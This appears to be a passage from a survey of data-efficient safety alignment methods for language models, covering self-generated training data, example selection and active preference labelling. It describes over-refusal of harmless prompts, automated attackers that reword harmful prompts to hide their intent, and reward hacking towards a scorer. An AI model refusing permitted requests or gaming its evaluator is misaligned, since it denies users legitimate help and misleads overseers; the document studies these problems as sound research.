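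A model without safety training will write harmful answers, so it can supply both the safe and the harmful answer in a training pair. Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) use this in PT-ALIGN, a method described in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*. They report using fewer than 50 human annotations, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the seed examples. The model being trained divides ten categories of harm into topics and writes instructions on each topic. It also expands two short human-written rules, one for good behaviour and one for bad, into full sets of rules. It then writes a safe answer to each instruction under the good rules and a deliberately toxic one under the bad rules. This produced 16,020 instructions with two answers each.

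Training raises the probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the toxic one, token by token:

loss = −Σ log π(p_k) − λ · Σ log(1 − π(n_k))

p_k and n_k are the tokens of the safe and toxic answers, π is each token's probability given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and λ is 0.4. The second sum starts at the first token where the two answers differ. Otherwise, training would penalise any opening words the answers share, which would also make the safe answer less likely.

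The team tested Llama 2 13B, a base model, on questions with two answer choices. The model picked the more harmless answer 74.1% of the time before training and 98.3% after, while its score for picking the more helpful answer stayed at 81.4%. The success rate of an automated jailbreak method fell from 29.4% to 0.5%. Training on the safe answers alone also reached 98.3% on harmlessness but lowered the helpfulness score to 76.3%, so the toxic answers seem to help mainly by preserving helpfulness, though the difference is only three questions in a test of 59. The amount of generated data made a clearer difference, with harmlessness rising from about 86% after 2,000 examples to 98% after 16,000.

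Both methods borrow from an outside model whose own training used human labels. ALMA, from Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, starts instead with Meta's Llama 3 8B base model and 9,000 labelled examples. Of these, 5,000 are prompts with answers, and 4,000 are human ratings of answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The base model writes new prompts after seeing a few of the originals. A copy trained on the ratings acts as judge, and its score for an answer is an average over the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

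score = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 10 · P(10)

This distinguishes between two answers that would both receive a 9. It raised the judge's accuracy on a standard test from 66.9% to 84.6%.

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and the judge picked the best one. The team then trained again from the base model, using all the answers picked so far. To keep the answers varied, they sampled from two early versions of the model as well as the latest. Using only the latest version reinforced its factual errors.

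The final model scored 8.22 out of 10 with GPT-4o as judge, while Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained on millions of human annotations, scored 8.25. Most of the improvement came before the loop began. The base model scored 4.00, training on the 5,000 seed answers raised this to 7.94, and ten rounds of generation added the last 0.28. Those rounds required about 100 million sampled answers and roughly five days on 512 H100 processors, which is a lot of computation to save human labels. The tests measured general helpfulness, and Yasunaga and colleagues leave safety alignment to future work. ALMA therefore shows how much a base model can improve from a small seed set, but not whether it would learn to refuse well.

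### Topics the generator neglects

A generator that imitates examples tends to repeat common subjects. ALMA's 100 million prompts included many requests like planning a three-day trip to Seattle, and few long or specialised ones, such as medical questions with detailed symptoms and test results. The team grouped the prompts into a million clusters by their internal representations in the base model, then drew at most one prompt per cluster in each round. This raised the average score from 7.79 to 7.89, with larger gains on the harder tests. But clustering only rebalances the prompts already generated, so it can't add requests about a particular crime if the generator has never produced any.

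*DATA ADVISOR* (2024) describes a way to look for such gaps during generation. A language model keeps a short list of the kinds of harm already in the dataset. At each step, it identifies a kind of harm missing from the list, such as cyberbullying, and the generator writes prompts about it. The model then updates the list. Self-Instruct, by contrast, gives the generator no information about the dataset as a whole.

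The researchers generated 10,000 prompts with each method, had Llama 2 Chat write safe answers, and trained three 7-billion-parameter base models. On CatQA, a test with questions from 11 categories of harm, the models trained with the advisor gave safe answers an average of 10.1 percentage points more often. On questions from BeaverTails, the advantage was 4.6 points. The advisor's prompts were also less repetitive. Of their eight-word sequences, 91.8% were distinct, compared with less than 42% for Self-Instruct.

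The advisor makes mistakes, but the process still works. The researchers found that 84% of the list updates were accurate and 75% of the suggested topics were new. New topics were not always relevant, however. Later suggestions included "conceptual discombobulation", for which the generator wrote a question about how to unsettle people by challenging the foundations of their philosophical beliefs. A model that learns to refuse this question may also refuse legitimate questions about philosophy. Training on the safety data alone made more than 99% of one model's answers safe but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 16.9%, to below the untrained model's score. The researchers avoided this drop by mixing in 9,000 ordinary instructions.

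### Examples aimed at current weaknesses

Wide coverage can still waste effort on requests the model already handles well. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) built Self-MOA, a loop that looks for prompts on which the current model fails. They used four open models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters, after removing the models' earlier safety training.

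Each of 15 rounds starts with 1,000 harmful prompts. Helper models write variations on these prompts, then reword the variations to make the harmful purpose less obvious. A filter drops any that closely resemble earlier prompts. The model in training (the target) then answers each prompt several times. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and another model, UltraLM, scores them for helpfulness. If a prompt draws an answer that is both unsafe and useful to the person asking, the system saves it. After collecting about 1,000 of these successes, the system retrains the helpers on them, which directs later prompts towards the target's remaining weaknesses.

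The same scores determine the preference pairs. The system ranks the answers to a prompt by helpfulness, then pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps a pair if the answers differ by more than 0.1 in either helpfulness or safety. The more helpful answer counts as chosen, and safety enters through an extra term in the DPO loss:

loss = −average of log σ(β · [Δ − w · (s⁺ − s⁻)])

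As before, Δ measures how far training has shifted probability towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The safety scores of the two answers are s⁺ and s⁻, and w is 0.99. The extra term strengthens the push towards the more helpful answer if that answer is also safer, and weakens the push without reversing it if the answer is less safe. The safety gains therefore probably depend on UltraLM often rating the safer answer as more helpful.

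The target model trains after every 1,000 or so new pairs, and the updated model answers the prompts in the next round. This happened five to eight times, depending on the model. The comparison models had the same kind of multi-objective training on about 70,000 human-supervised pairs from the Peking University data. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data.

On six sets of harmful or provocative prompts, average safety scores were 41.2% better than those of the starting models and 17.1% better than those of the comparison models. These percentages are relative changes in an automatic harm score, not in the number of harmful answers. Helpfulness scores on the same prompts were 9.4% lower than those of the starting models and 6.75% lower than those of the comparison models. Some of this loss is desirable, since a harmful answer can score high for helpfulness. On harmless prompts, helpfulness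 was 4.1% lower than in the starting models and about the same as in the comparison models.

The models that scored these tests were different from those that had scored the training data, which makes it less likely that the target had merely learned to please its own scorers. Saha and colleagues also had four experienced annotators rate answers to 30 prompts per model, with one annotator per answer. On average, the annotators rated Self-MOA 7.94% higher for safety and 2.67% higher for helpfulness than training on the human-supervised pairs. The safety ratings, out of 5, varied considerably between models:

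| Model | Starting model | Human-supervised pairs | Self-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 |

The average advantage comes entirely from Gemma 2, which barely improved with the human-supervised pairs, for reasons the study does not explain. Across the other three models, the two methods are practically tied, averaging 3.60 and 3.61. A tie would still be a good result for a method that uses far fewer pairs, but it is weaker evidence for the superiority of generated data over human-supervised data than the headline figure is. Saha and colleagues caution that the improvements concern safety as the automatic evaluators define it, and do not guarantee agreement with human judgement.

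### Guidelines written from errors

The methods in the previous section began with principles or policies that people had written, but a model can also write its own guideline and use its failures to improve it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, gave Qwen3 reasoning models a small labelled set of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, and asked each model for a guideline to tell them apart. The model generated more prompts of both kinds and applied its guideline to them. It then revised the guideline using up to eight harmful prompts that it had failed to refuse and eight harmless ones that it had refused. After four revisions, it kept the version that scored best in its own tests. In five of six cases, GPT-4o's evaluation favoured the same version.

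The researchers averaged the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely and the share of harmless prompts that it answered. Adding the guideline to the prompt raised this average by 20.0 to 45.5 points for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Much of the gain did not require a custom guideline. The researchers also tested two fixed texts, a short safety reminder and OpenAI's published usage policies, and the better of the two scored 1.5 to 13.4 points below the custom guideline.

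The 4-billion-parameter model could follow a good guideline but had trouble writing one. Its own guideline treated clearly fictional requests as acceptable, although jailbreaks often present harmful requests as fiction. The model did better with OpenAI's policies than with this guideline. With the 8-billion model's guideline, its score on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, rose from 77.6% to 92.8%.

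As in deliberative alignment, the team then generated answers with the guideline present and trained the models on those answers with the guideline removed. With about 200 examples of each kind, the two larger models kept gains of 13.3 to 14.1 points on WildJailbreak. The 8-billion-parameter model handled 90.0% of harmful prompts safely, up from 48.6%, but answered only 83.3% of the harmless lookalikes, down from 96.7%. Adding more examples eventually worsened this balance because over-refusal rose sharply. Attacks tailored to the trained models still succeeded in at least 28% of cases.

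### Self-play and drift towards the scorer

Training on the highest-scoring answers can lead to reward hacking even without reinforcement learning. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 200 answers will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical answer, but the scorer will also overrate it by about as much. As with any AI judge, consistent errors do more harm than random ones like these. If the process is repeated, each new round starts with a model that has already learned the scorer's consistent errors.

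Yasunaga and colleagues checked for this by rating their judge's choices with a separate reward model. The ratings kept rising as they sampled more answers, up to 200, so as far as the second model could measure, real improvement outweighed the drift. But two scorers may share a preference, and a fixed scorer misses the same problems in every round.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the scorer as well. The system has an attacker that writes harmful prompts, a defender that answers them and an evaluator that classifies the answers. All three start as copies of the same Qwen3 model, and the system trains them in turn with reinforcement learning. The starting prompts are 200 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, each reworded in nine ways to give 1,800. The defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe answer with useful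 guidance, so training favors safe, useful answers over plain refusals.

After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen on two public safety tests, from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. The defender's scores in reasoning, code and instruction following stayed about the same.

Self-play can also narrow the data. An attacker that finds one successful prompt tends to repeat it, so Tan and colleagues reward it for succeeding against several different models and penalise similarity to its earlier successes. Its prompts scored 0.588 on a measure of diversity with both the penalty and the three-way loop, but only 0.004 with neither, so a defender trained against the attacker without them would have learned to resist little more than one kind of attack. That attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model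 but only 0.2% of the time against a more resistant one, where the full system succeeded 6.6% of the time.

The evaluator learns from labels that several other models produce by majority vote. On a test of distinguishing unsafe answers, plain refusals and useful guidance, the 14-billion-parameter version's accuracy improved from 97.0% to 98.2%. The 4-billion-parameter version reached only 56.2%, yet its judgments set the rewards for the other two models. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors over successive rounds.

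## Selecting a small set of training examples

Models can generate tens of thousands of safety examples, but training may need only a small fraction of them. Several research groups start with a large pool and look for a few hundred or a few thousand examples that work as well as the full pool. Training on fewer examples takes less computation, but it saves human labels only if people would otherwise have labelled the examples left out, and in most of this work the pool already exists.

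### The effect of set size

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which later work on small safety sets often refers to, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three base models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They randomly sampled red-team questions from an Anthropic dataset, then used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into instructions and write the answers. The researchers reviewed the answers, most of which were refusals, by hand.

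Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Training with 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall, but the added examples made the model overcautious. With 2,000 of them, it treated as dangerous more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

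These numbers are dated, since the models were early open ones with no previous safety training and the tests contained no jailbreaks. But the examples were a random sample. If a few hundred random examples bring most of the benefit, each selection method below has to beat a random set of the same size, and matching a much larger set is weak evidence that its selection helps.

Models trained on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the same requests reworded as instructions to write a guide. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that over-refusal arose because the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

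### Choosing by quality score

One way to choose examples is to have a strong language model grade them. *STAR-1*, the open version of deliberative alignment, began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, written by people, by models or from templates. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and an answer for each, and GPT-4o then scored every example out of 10 on three criteria: whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant policy rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and agreed with the answer. Of these, 2,368 examples received full marks on all three.

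The team then thinned out the commonest kinds of example until 1,000 remained. At each step they removed the example with the highest value of

(share of the set from its source) × (share of the set in its harm category)

The value is zero unless both the source and the category are at least as common as average. An example from a source that supplies 30% of the set, in a category that makes up 20% of it, has a value of 0.06, so it goes before an example with a value of 0.04.

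Training on these 1,000 examples raised one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's share of safe answers from 45.4% to 93.3%, averaged over four tests. Training on 1,000 examples with medium scores raised it to only 83.9%. Averaged over this model and a smaller one, the high-scoring set did 11.9 percentage points better, which is good evidence that GPT-4o's scores are informative. The comparison does not show how much better the scores are than random selection, because it did not include 1,000 random examples from the same pool.

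*STAR-1* also includes results for SafeChain, an earlier set of reasoning examples that do not cite a safety policy. Training on a random 1,000 of these brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 67.1%, and training on all 40,000 brought it to 70.6%, a gain of only 3.5 points from forty times as much data. The much larger gap between SafeChain and STAR-1 may come from how the examples were written as much as from how they were selected.

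The small set still caused over-refusal. To reduce it, the team had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and kept 915 after filtering. With these added, two models answered 78.1% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 68.9%, but the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Adding these 915 requests nearly doubled the training set. The figure of 1,000 also leaves out most of the computation, since models had to write and score about 41,000 answers to select the examples.

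### Choosing by the model's own refusal signal

A quality score is the same for every model, although models differ in what they still need to learn. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the examples that a particular reasoning model handles worst. They trained a probe, a very small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether it is about to refuse:

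refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, a list of numbers inside the model that represents the text up to a given token. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from examples of refusals and ordinary answers. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rises while the model reasons about a harmful request and then stays high. It drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, and the model complies. Better-aligned models show little or no drop. Yin and colleagues concluded that the weak models can already recognise harmful requests, so a few well-chosen examples might be enough to make them refuse. They ranked training examples by

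drop = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end

If the score reaches 0.9 during the reasoning and ends at 0.2, the drop is 0.7. The selected set consists of the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of 40,000 from WildJailbreak's training data. The table gives attack success rates for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 7 billion parameters.

| Selection | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
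|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard as judge | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusal signal | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieves most of the improvement, but attacks still succeed two to six times as often as they do after training on all 40,000. On a general knowledge test, the models trained on 700 examples scored 1.0 and 1.8 points higher than those trained on the full set.

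Yin and colleagues write that the other two filters needed 21,566 and 5,616 examples to get similar results, but those numbers appear to be how many examples passed each filter. Keyword rules and guard models only mark examples as pass or fail, so they can't rank them to select a top 700. A random 700 would have been an easy comparison to add, and the results of Bianchi and colleagues suggest it would do fairly well. The comparison also doesn't test for over-refusal.

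The probe takes little compute, but the model has to generate its reasoning for every candidate prompt before the probe can score it. The ranking applies only to that model, and computing it requires access to the model's internal states.

### Choosing for coverage

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also read a model's internal states, but they use them to describe the prompts. They aim to cover as many kinds of harm as possible. Their dataset, Less is Safer, has 2,400 examples. Half are harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, a machine-generated set of about 19,000, and half are harmless prompts that look harmful.

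The description comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. This one is applied to a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B and has 131,072 features, of which about 50 are active for each token. Many respond to a recognisable theme, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes. A prompt has a feature if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens.

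Most features have nothing to do with safety, since they respond to punctuation, grammar or programming code. To find the relevant ones, the team compared how often each feature appears in TRIDENT-Edge with how often it appears in Alpaca, a set of general instructions:

score = log(p_safety / (1 − p_safety)) − log(p_general / (1 − p_general))

Each p is the share of prompts in that dataset that have the feature. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose one feature appears in 2% of the safety prompts and 0.1% of the general ones, and another appears in 52% and 50%. Both differences are about two percentage points, but the scores are 3.0 and 0.08. The log-odds score is high for a rare feature that appears almost only in harmful text.

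Li and colleagues count every feature with a positive score as a safety feature and use the size of the score only to break ties. A positive score means only that the feature is more common in TRIDENT-Edge than in Alpaca, so the definition is broad. It includes 54,390 of the 77,291 features that appear in TRIDENT-Edge, and one of the 50 highest-scoring features responds to pedicures and other beauty treatments.

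The selection then proceeds greedily. At each step it takes the prompt with the highest value of

(safety features not yet covered by the chosen prompts) / (words in the prompt)

A toy example with three prompts and a budget of two shows how this works:

| Prompt | Words | Safety features | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | fraud, tax, forgery, concealment | 4/10 = 0.40 | already chosen |
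| B | 6 | fraud, stalking | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| C | 40 | fraud, tax, threats, weapons, hacking | 5/40 = 0.13 | 3/40 = 0.08 |

The procedure selects prompt A first. A covers fraud and tax, so B would then add one new feature and C would add three, but the procedure selects B because it is much shorter. If it didn't divide by length, it would select C first and then A, which together cover seven features, while A and B cover only five.

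Dividing by length therefore gives up some coverage for a given number of examples, but it keeps long jailbreaks from filling the set. Long prompts have more features of every kind, so an undivided count favors them. To test the choice, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,200 harmful prompts picked in five ways from TRIDENT-Core, a related set of 26,000. Averaged over six tests, the share of unsafe answers was 13.1% with random prompts, 12.2% with prompts from different clusters of meaning, 10.9% with the undivided count and 8.9% with the count per word. Prompts chosen to cover as few features as possible gave 13.2%, about the same as random ones.

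### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The other half of Less is Safer starts from 1,200 prompts in OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The team also selected these by their features, then made them harder by having Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite them to sound more dangerous. If a guard model does not flag the new version, Gemini rewrites it again. If the guard does flag it, a judge checks whether the prompt is actually harmful and, if so, sends it back with a reason.

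In one case, the original prompt was a request for help with a strongly worded message to a public figure. The first rewrite was a request for ways to track an official's private schedule, which the judge rejected as stalking. The second was a request for ways to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval at each one. The guard flagged this as controversial and the judge accepted it. A model then wrote an answer that recommends official websites and newsletters and warns against harassment. An experienced content reviewer checked 200 of the finished prompts and found 91% suitable.

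Li and colleagues also varied the number of harmful and harmless training prompts. With harmful prompts alone, going from 600 to 1,200 reduced unsafe answers from 2.75% to 0.85%, and another 600 reduced them only to 0.70%. Over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. Adding 1,200 harmless prompts to 1,200 harmful ones cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe answers rose slightly, to 1.10%. The test prompts came from the same sources and rewriting process as the training data, so these rates are much lower than on independent tests.

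### Where the gain comes from

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues started from two checkpoints, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained only on general instructions and the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. They trained both on every dataset with the same settings. In the table, "unsafe" is the average share of unsafe answers over six sets of harmful prompts, and "over-refusal" is the average share of harmless prompts refused over five tests. F1 combines the corresponding success rates (100% minus each average), as it did for rule-based rewards.

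| Training data | Examples | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 64.3 | 5.1% | 35.4% | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 | 2.8% | 40.3% | 74.0 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.5 | 10.2% | 33.2% | 76.6 |
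| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.7 |

Less is Safer has the highest F1 on both models, even compared with a dataset more than a hundred times larger. Much of this advantage comes from what the larger datasets lack. On Llama, a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge do nearly as well as all 19,000. On Qwen, they do better, because the full set makes the model refuse more. Once a model refuses almost every harmful request, training on more harmful prompts can do little except increase over-refusal.

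The gain over TRIDENT-Edge comes entirely from less over-refusal, and safety gets worse. On jailbreaks from the S-Eval collection, one of the six tests, the Qwen model trained on Less is Safer gave unsafe answers 26.2% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the one trained on the random TRIDENT-Edge set. On plain harmful requests from the same collection, the rates were 16.3% and 3.9%. A developer who cares most about misuse might well prefer the TRIDENT-Edge model despite its lower F1. The gain over the full WildJailbreak set comes mostly from better safety on Llama and from less over-refusal on Qwen.

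The harmless prompts explain most of this. When the team trained the Llama model on 2,400 harmful prompts chosen by their features, and no harmless ones, unsafe answers fell to 2.1%, about the same as with random prompts. Over-refusal rose to 56.5%, and the F1 was 60.3, lower than the 64.3 for the random set. Feature-based selection did better in the earlier test with 1,200 prompts, but that test used a learning rate ten times lower, which the team had picked partly because it made differences between datasets easy to see. With ordinary training, a random sample of harmful prompts seems good enough.

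Selection may matter more for the harmless half. In another version of the dataset, a language model chose the safety-related features for both halves by reading a description of each feature. Unsafe answers stayed about the same, but over-refusal on Llama rose from 27.7% to 39.1% and F1 fell to 74.4. On Qwen, F1 fell by only 1.2 points. The most useful missing comparison is a set of 1,200 random harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless ones rewritten from random starting points. The nearest substitute is WildJailbreak, which also contains harmless prompts that look harmful. A random sample of 2,400 from it scored about 11 points lower than Less is Safer on both models.

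Unlike the refusal signal, the selected examples transfer between models. Li and colleagues chose them using Llama's features, and the set worked at least as well on Qwen. They report 0.99 GPU-hours for fine-tuning on this set, compared with 289.2 for WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak figure is for its original recipe, which mixes in a large general dataset, so the difference is not due to selection alone.

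### Reasons instead of stock refusals

All of these methods choose prompts or whole examples, but the form of the answers also affects how many examples a model can be trained on before it over-refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses safety examples from the 2023 dataset of Bianchi and colleagues, in which most answers open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then explain why. A language model rewrote each answer in three versions: the stock refusal alone, the refusal followed by the reasons, and the reasons alone. For example, the reasons-only answer to a question about blowing up a house states that this is illegal and dangerous, without an apology or an explicit refusal.

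They trained four base models on each version, together with 1,024 general instructions. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered, so higher is better.

| Safety examples | Stock refusal alone | Refusal, then reasons | Reasons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

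When the examples contain only stock refusals, every doubling of the data makes over-refusal worse. The amount of data hardly matters for this model when the examples contain only reasons, although the other three models answered 7 to 11 points fewer harmless prompts at 2,048 examples than at 256. The way GPT-3.5 phrased its refusals therefore probably caused much of the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found at 2,000 examples. Adding reasons after a stock refusal does not solve the problem.

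A fixed opening made the model answer fewer harmless prompts even when the opening was not a refusal. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reasons-only answer reduced the share answered from 71% to 44%. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal, the model answered 55%, which was more than with a single wording but less than with no refusal. Kim and Kim suggest that a fixed opening is easy to associate with single words in the prompt. To test this, they added the refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. They repeated this with four other words, and each time the model trained to refuse on a given word answered the fewest harmless questions that contained it.

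Reasons that named the requested action worked better than general ones. For instance, a specific reason explained why counterfeiting money is illegal, rather than why "this kind of behavior" is illegal. After training on 256 examples with specific reasons, the Llama model answered 80% of the harmless prompts.

Training on reasons alone made the models slightly less safe than training on refusals with reasons. With 256 examples, the Llama model complied with 6% of the requests in one harmful set after training on reasons alone, compared with 2% after training on refusals with reasons. With 512 examples, the rates for Mistral 7B were 12% and 3%. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, however, the two kinds of training gave about the same results for both models.

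The best form of answer also depends on the model. *STAR-1* reports that deleting the chain of thought from its training examples lowered the safety of three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points. The same change made three ordinary chat models safer, raising their share of safe answers from 93.1% to 96.7%.

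## Directing scarce human labels to the cases that need them

Selecting examples saves human work only if it happens before people label them. For preference data, a model can generate far more pairs of answers than people could compare, so the developer must choose which pairs to show people. They can label the pairs that would improve a reward model most, an approach called active learning, or check the pairs that an AI labeller probably got wrong.

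### Choosing informative pairs

Active learning proceeds in rounds. A reward model trained on the labels so far scores a pool of unlabelled pairs, a rule picks a batch, people choose the better answer in each pair, and the developer retrains the model. The rule needs a measure of how much a label would teach. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take theirs from the statistical theory of experimental design. They treat a reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, which are the outputs of the reward model's second-to-last layer. If z is the difference between the two answers' features, and p is the predicted Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer wins, one label adds

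information = p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

The matrix z zᵀ holds the product of every two entries of z, so it shows which features differ and by how much. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both outcomes are equally likely and approaches zero as one becomes certain. Shen and colleagues compare an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player.

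The determinant of the sum of all the labels' matrices measures how precisely the labels jointly determine the weights. A D-optimal design picks the batch that maximizes this determinant.

Suppose a reward model uses only two features, the length of an answer and the amount of harmful detail in it. Earlier labels have supplied 4 units of information about length and 0.25 about harmful detail, so the determinant is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The model currently gives length a weight of 0 and takes off 2 points for each unit of harmful detail. There is time to label one of three pairs:

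| Pair | Difference between the answers | p for the likelier winner | Information added | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 3 units of harmful detail | 0.998 | 0.022 on harmful detail | 4 × 0.272 = 1.09 |
| Redundant | 1 unit of length | 0.50 | 0.25 on length | 4.25 × 0.25 = 1.06 |
| Useful | 1 unit of harmful detail | 0.88 | 0.105 on harmful detail | 4 × 0.355 = 1.42 |

An annotator would almost certainly confirm the model's prediction for the obvious pair. The model can't predict the outcome for the redundant pair, but there is already good evidence that length hardly matters. Picking the pair with p closest to 0.5 would select the redundant pair, and picking the pair with the largest difference in reward would select the obvious one.

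Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, including both of these simpler rules and D-optimal design, on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness prompts with three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random set of 20,000 candidates. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts the information from earlier labels, as in the example, ranked held-out answers more accurately than the other methods for the same number of labels. The results of these two methods also varied less between runs.

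An existing reward model supplied every label in this experiment, so no people took part. The model could compare answers to two different prompts as easily as two answers to the same prompt, and allowing such comparisons made most methods more efficient. People would probably find it harder to judge whether a reply about bribery is better than a reply about hacking.

D-optimal design can also spend labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that it considers how uncertain a predicted difference in reward is, but not whether the uncertainty could change the winner. If the difference lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the first answer wins in any case. If it lies between −0.5 and 1, the range is narrower but the winner is unknown. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

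(half the width of the range) − |estimated difference|

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the second. They also analyse a simple case with d separate features, one of which has a small weight ε. A rule that considers only the width needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

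Zhao and Jun simulated label collection by revealing stored human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) 50 at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early, then improved slowly. When the trained reward models were used to pick the best of eight new answers, the rule's advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero. Only the final layer of the reward model was trained, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule would work when the features change during training.

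### Active choice against random choice

Reward models are used to improve the behavior of language models, but a pair of answers that is useful for training one may not be useful for training the other. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open models each wrote an answer, and a selection method picked two for comparison. The team used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on scales from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat.

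| Selection method | What it selects | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two answers that are probably good | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst answer | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
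| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Three established active-learning methods, InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB, did worse than random choice after DPO. DTS tended to pair two strong answers, with average quality scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. DRTS, one of the paper's two new methods, paired answers that averaged 4.75 and 1.97. With DRTS or the other new method, DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs.

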